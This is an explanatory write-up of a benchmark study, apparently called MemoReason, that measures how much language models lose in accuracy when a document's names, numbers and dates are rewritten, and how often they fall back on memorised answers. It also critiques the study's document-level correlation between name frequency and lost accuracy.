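| | Original documents | Rewritten documents | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 3.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 1.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 |
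| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | 2.8 |

These averages include questions that the document doesn't answer and questions whose answer stays the same after rewriting. On reasoning questions whose answer changed, every model lost 6.5 to 8.1 points. Familiar content still helps recent models use a document, but the effect is far smaller than the differences in the early arithmetic tests.

The models rarely repeated memorised answers. When they got a reasoning question about a rewritten document wrong, they gave the original document's answer only 1.0 to 3.2% of the time. The rate could be low because the invented names didn't prompt the models to recall the original, so the researchers also tested versions that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate stayed between about 2 and 3% in the four models they tested.

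This measure counts only final answers, but memory could also interfere at an earlier step. Suppose an article dates a country's liberation to 1944 and its new constitution to 1958, and the rewritten version changes these years to 1938 and 1949. The gap between the two events shrinks from 14 years to 11. A model that used 1944 from memory and 1949 from the prompt would answer 5, which matches neither. Checking wrong answers for such mixtures would show whether models use single facts from memory in the calculation.

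Unfamiliar names accounted for only part of the losses. On questions whose answer stayed the same, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points when the researchers replaced only the names and 0.6 when they replaced only the numbers and dates. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 1.7 points with new names and 4.5 with new numbers and dates. Only the 3.8-point and 4.5-point losses were statistically significant.

More reasoning did not reduce the loss. GPT-OSS-20B lost 3.1 points at the lowest of three reasoning settings and about 4.4 at the other two, a difference that could be due to chance. Reasoning did narrow the gap between popular and rare facts in Gemini 3 Pro. It may give a model another chance to find a stored fact, which would help little when the document already contains the facts and the difficulty is working with unfamiliar ones.

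### Why a document average can miss an effect of name frequency

*MemoReason* examines whether a name seen a million times in training helps more than one seen a thousand times, which comparing real names with invented ones doesn't show. It uses OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data are open. For each document, it averages the training counts of all the replaced names, takes the logarithm, and compares the result with the loss in accuracy on that document.

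If more frequent names helped more, replacing them should have caused larger losses. The correlation between average name frequency and the average loss from replacement was −0.103, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.252 to 0.028. The direction of the relationship is therefore unclear, though anything more than a small positive correlation is unlikely. Averages over documents could easily hide an effect of individual names, however.

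One reason is that a single very common name can dominate the average. For example, if one of a document's 20 names occurs 100 million times in the training data and the others occur 10,000 times each, the average is about 5 million. A document whose 20 names all occur 5 million times has about the same average. The analysis treats the two documents as equally familiar, although 19 of the names in the first are 500 times rarer. Taking the logarithm of each count before averaging would reduce this problem.

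Most questions also depend on only a few of the names. Averaging over a document hides any difference in accuracy between, for example, a question about a famous astronaut and one about an obscure engineer. A third of the questions have no answer in the document, and another third keep the same answer after rewriting. These questions lost less accuracy overall in OLMo-3-7B-Think, so including them makes any effect look smaller.

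The loss for a single document is also a noisy measurement. Accuracy on the original version rests on 12 answers, so one more mistake changes it by 8.3 points, which is more than the model's average loss of 5.3. If every question were equally hard and the model had an 81% chance of answering each correctly, the standard deviation of a document's accuracy would be

√(0.81 × 0.19 / 12) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 points. Such noise makes a correlation across 100 documents weaker than the underlying relationship.

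All the articles are on famous subjects, so the sample may contain few documents in which most of the names are rare. If extra mentions stop helping once a name is familiar enough, these documents are unlikely to show an effect of training exposure. The researchers note that their result does not rule out such an effect.

Analysing individual questions would avoid several of these problems. One could count only the names each question requires and compare questions about common and rare names within the same document. The researchers have published the questions and the replaced names, so the analysis would need new counts but no new documents.
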